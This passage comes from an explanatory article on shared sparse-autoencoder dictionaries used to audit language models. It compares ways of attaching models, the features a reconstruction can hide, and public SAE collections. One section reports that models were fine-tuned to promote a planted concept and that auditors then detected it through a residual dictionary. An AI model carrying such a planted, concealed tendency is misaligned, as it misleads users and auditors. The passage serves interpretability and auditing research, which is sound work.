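The team also attached the Gemma model left out of training and Qwen3.5 2B, both by other routes. Qwen3.5 2B is a hybrid in which three of every four blocks use linear attention, which takes less compute to combine information from earlier tokens. The figures are percentages of the variance that each model's own SAE explains.

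| How the model joined | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|
| New encoder and decoder | 98 | 97 |
| New decoder only | 80 | 88 |
| Linear map to Qwen3 and back | 69 | 67 |

The last row is modelled on Atlas-Alignment. The software maps the new model's activations onto Qwen3's, runs them through Qwen3's encoder and decoder, and maps the result back. The score includes losses from both maps, but an auditor who only wants labels needs just the first map. Regression also beat orthogonal Procrustes here, whereas Puri and colleagues mostly found the opposite when they searched for concepts.

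The linear map did much better at selecting features. Gemma and the other three models agreed on an average of 60 of the 128 features active at a given point in the text with a new encoder, and 58 with the linear map. A linear map may therefore find most of the right labels for ordinary text while failing to reproduce nearly a third of what the model's own SAE captures. An auditor would see plausible labels and could easily overlook the missing part.

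The training procedure greatly affected the results for Qwen3.5, the hybrid model. When its new encoder learned only from features that the original four models selected, Qwen3.5 voting alone reached 43 per cent of its own SAE's performance. When the encoder also selected features itself in half of the training steps, Qwen3.5 reached 97 per cent. The dictionary and the model were the same both times, so the lower figure does not show that hybrids represent text differently.

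Kim and colleagues excluded Gemma 3 4B after it failed a linear screening test, but SharedSAE included a smaller Gemma 3 model without difficulty. The studies used different layers and model sizes, so their results do not contradict each other, but failing a linear test is weak grounds for excluding a model.

### What a good reconstruction can hide

A frozen dictionary cannot add features for new concepts. If Gemma has a concept that the other three models lack, the new encoder must ignore it, spread it over existing features, or assign it to a feature the other models rarely use. In the last case, the reconstruction would be good but the label would be wrong. The agreement between attached and original models suggests that this is uncommon, but that agreement is a median over thousands of features, so it could miss exceptions.

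Joint training has a milder version of the problem because it favors shared features, much as crosscoders do. Suppose one feature gets a score of 0.3 from a single model and another gets 0.1 from each of four. The totals are 0.3 and 0.4, so the shared feature is selected. Letting one model select the features alone helps only partly, because the other models' activations must still be reconstructed from the same selection.

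Ognev and colleagues looked for exclusive features and found 1,144 that were selected often in only one model, but most were also present in the other models at lower strength. After closer checks, only 24 features, or 0.07 per cent of the dictionary, responded in a single model, 21 of them in Gemma. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder, which reserves places for exclusive features, had thousands for each model, although many were probably false. The number of exclusive features depends heavily on how many places a dictionary reserves for them.

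When the team prevented a model from selecting the features that only it used often, the model's explained variance changed by only about 0.001. A dictionary that had never learned those features would have scored almost as well, so an auditor should not rely on average reconstruction.

Another test was a search for features matching 13 families of concepts known from earlier research. A feature counted only if it responded to the concept in all four models. This is a sensible way to find shared features, such as one for praise in both English and French, but it excludes any feature that one of the models lacks.

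### How far one label carries over

A shared dictionary saves effort only if its labels are clear and hold for every model. Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 features, had a language model describe each, and scored every description separately in all four models. Only 10.6 per cent of the feature-model pairs reached the team's threshold for clarity. Many descriptions were vague, such as "word-initial uppercase fragment". The dedicated SAEs reached the threshold in only 4 to 10 per cent of cases, so sharing does not explain the low rate.

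Clear labels did transfer between models. Descriptions that passed the threshold in at least one model had an average clarity of 0.85 across all four. In another test, the team labeled 90 features independently for each model, using that model's strongest examples. For 88 of the features, all four labels named the same concept. The team had picked most of these features partly because their activity correlated well across models, so the result does not describe a typical feature.

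A feature's effect on the output was less consistent across models. Across pairs of models, scores for how well a feature reflects the text a model reads correlated at 0.52, and scores for how strongly it affects the text a model writes correlated at 0.48. For example, strengthening a feature for geological layers made Gemma more likely to write "sedimentary" and Qwen more likely to write the equivalent words in Chinese. An auditor can reuse the label but would have to retest the feature's effects in each model.

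All the training text was English, and the results cover one layer in models with one to two billion parameters. Larger models may fit less well. In the common space that Kim and colleagues built, encoding and decoding preserved 98 per cent of the variance for Qwen3 1.7B but only 59 per cent for Qwen3 14B.

### A second dictionary for the remainder

An auditor can also keep the shared dictionary and study what it leaves out. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) train a dictionary on a panel of four models. To add a fifth, they fit only a decoder, the second route in the table above. They then train a second, small dictionary on the residual, which is what the panel's features don't reconstruct.

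Two panels draw on the same five models, but one leaves out Mistral and the other leaves out Qwen2.5. Comparing them shows how the fit changes when a model's family is missing from the reference.

| Subject model | Variance explained when in the panel | Variance explained when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% | 27% |

Excluding a model clearly made the fit worse, but part of the drop follows from the method. A panel model's own activations help determine which features are active, while an excluded model's decoder has to predict its activations from features computed only from the other four models. Ognev and colleagues improved the fit by adding an encoder, which suggests that much of this loss is avoidable.

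Wu and Che tested the residual dictionary by training Mistral and Qwen to promote something unusual, such as a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They ranked features by how much more active each was in answers showing this behaviour than in ordinary answers. With the residual dictionary, a feature for the planted concept ranked first in every run. In Mistral, the highest-ranked related feature averaged 12th with a dedicated SAE and ninth with a crosscoder.

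This supports reading the residual, though the comparison was not quite fair. The residual dictionary was trained on the answers that contained the planted concept, while the other two needed 400 million tokens of training each. The auditor also had to know in advance which prompts would bring out the behaviour.

With ordinary Qwen2.5, the residual contained a group of features for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order before individual rights. Suppressing them reduced the share of law-and-order answers on the test questions from 100 to 42 per cent and did not affect unrelated answers. Wu and Che caution that the result depends on their panel of Western models, because "mechanisms shared by all panel members become normal under that panel". If the panel had included models closer to Qwen, its features might have covered this way of framing politics,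 and nothing would have appeared in the residual.

### A dictionary for each model

Interpretability researchers can train dictionaries on the model they want to examine, just as brain researchers can build a template for a single study. The features included then do not depend on any other model. The main obstacles are cost and the lack of common features for comparing models.

Large public collections now cover several families. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five of them.

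| Collection | Models | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Public |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Private |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Private |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Private |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | Instruction-tuned Qwen3 | Public |

The comparison covers only some popular releases, and none are for Mistral, OLMo or DeepSeek. Coverage is also uneven within a family. Gemma Scope has dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B but only for some layers of the 27B model. Lieberum and colleagues trained them mainly on base models, while most users talk to instruction-tuned versions, which may have features that the base models lack.

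In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen Team released dictionaries for seven models with up to 35 billion parameters (*Qwen-Scope*, 2026). There are 544 dictionaries, two for each of 272 layers. Six of the seven models are base versions. The team trained the dictionaries on text from its own pretraining data, and the features include one for classical Chinese prose, which a dictionary trained only on English web pages would be unlikely to have. When a Qwen model slipped into Chinese while answering in English, the team traced the problem to a feature for Chinese text and stopped it by suppressing that feature.

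A shared dictionary saves a lot of labelling but little training. SharedSAE has 32,768 features to describe, while four dedicated SAEs of the same dictionary size would have 131,072. It has 478 million parameters, as many as those four SAEs combined, and took about four hours to train on one GPU. Each test that attached a left-out model took less than an hour. Covering every layer would multiply the work for either approach, and sharing dictionaries between models with different numbers of layers would require a rule for pairing the layers.

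Dedicated dictionaries, each trained on one model, are harder to compare. Feature 500 in a Llama dictionary is unrelated to feature 500 in a Qwen dictionary, and the dictionaries differ in size, training text and number of active features. A label that appears in only one may therefore reflect a difference between the dictionaries rather than the models. A dedicated dictionary is better for examining one model closely, while a shared one is better for checking whether two models have a feature in common. For a model without a public dictionary, an auditor would have to train one or attach the model to a dictionary built from other models.
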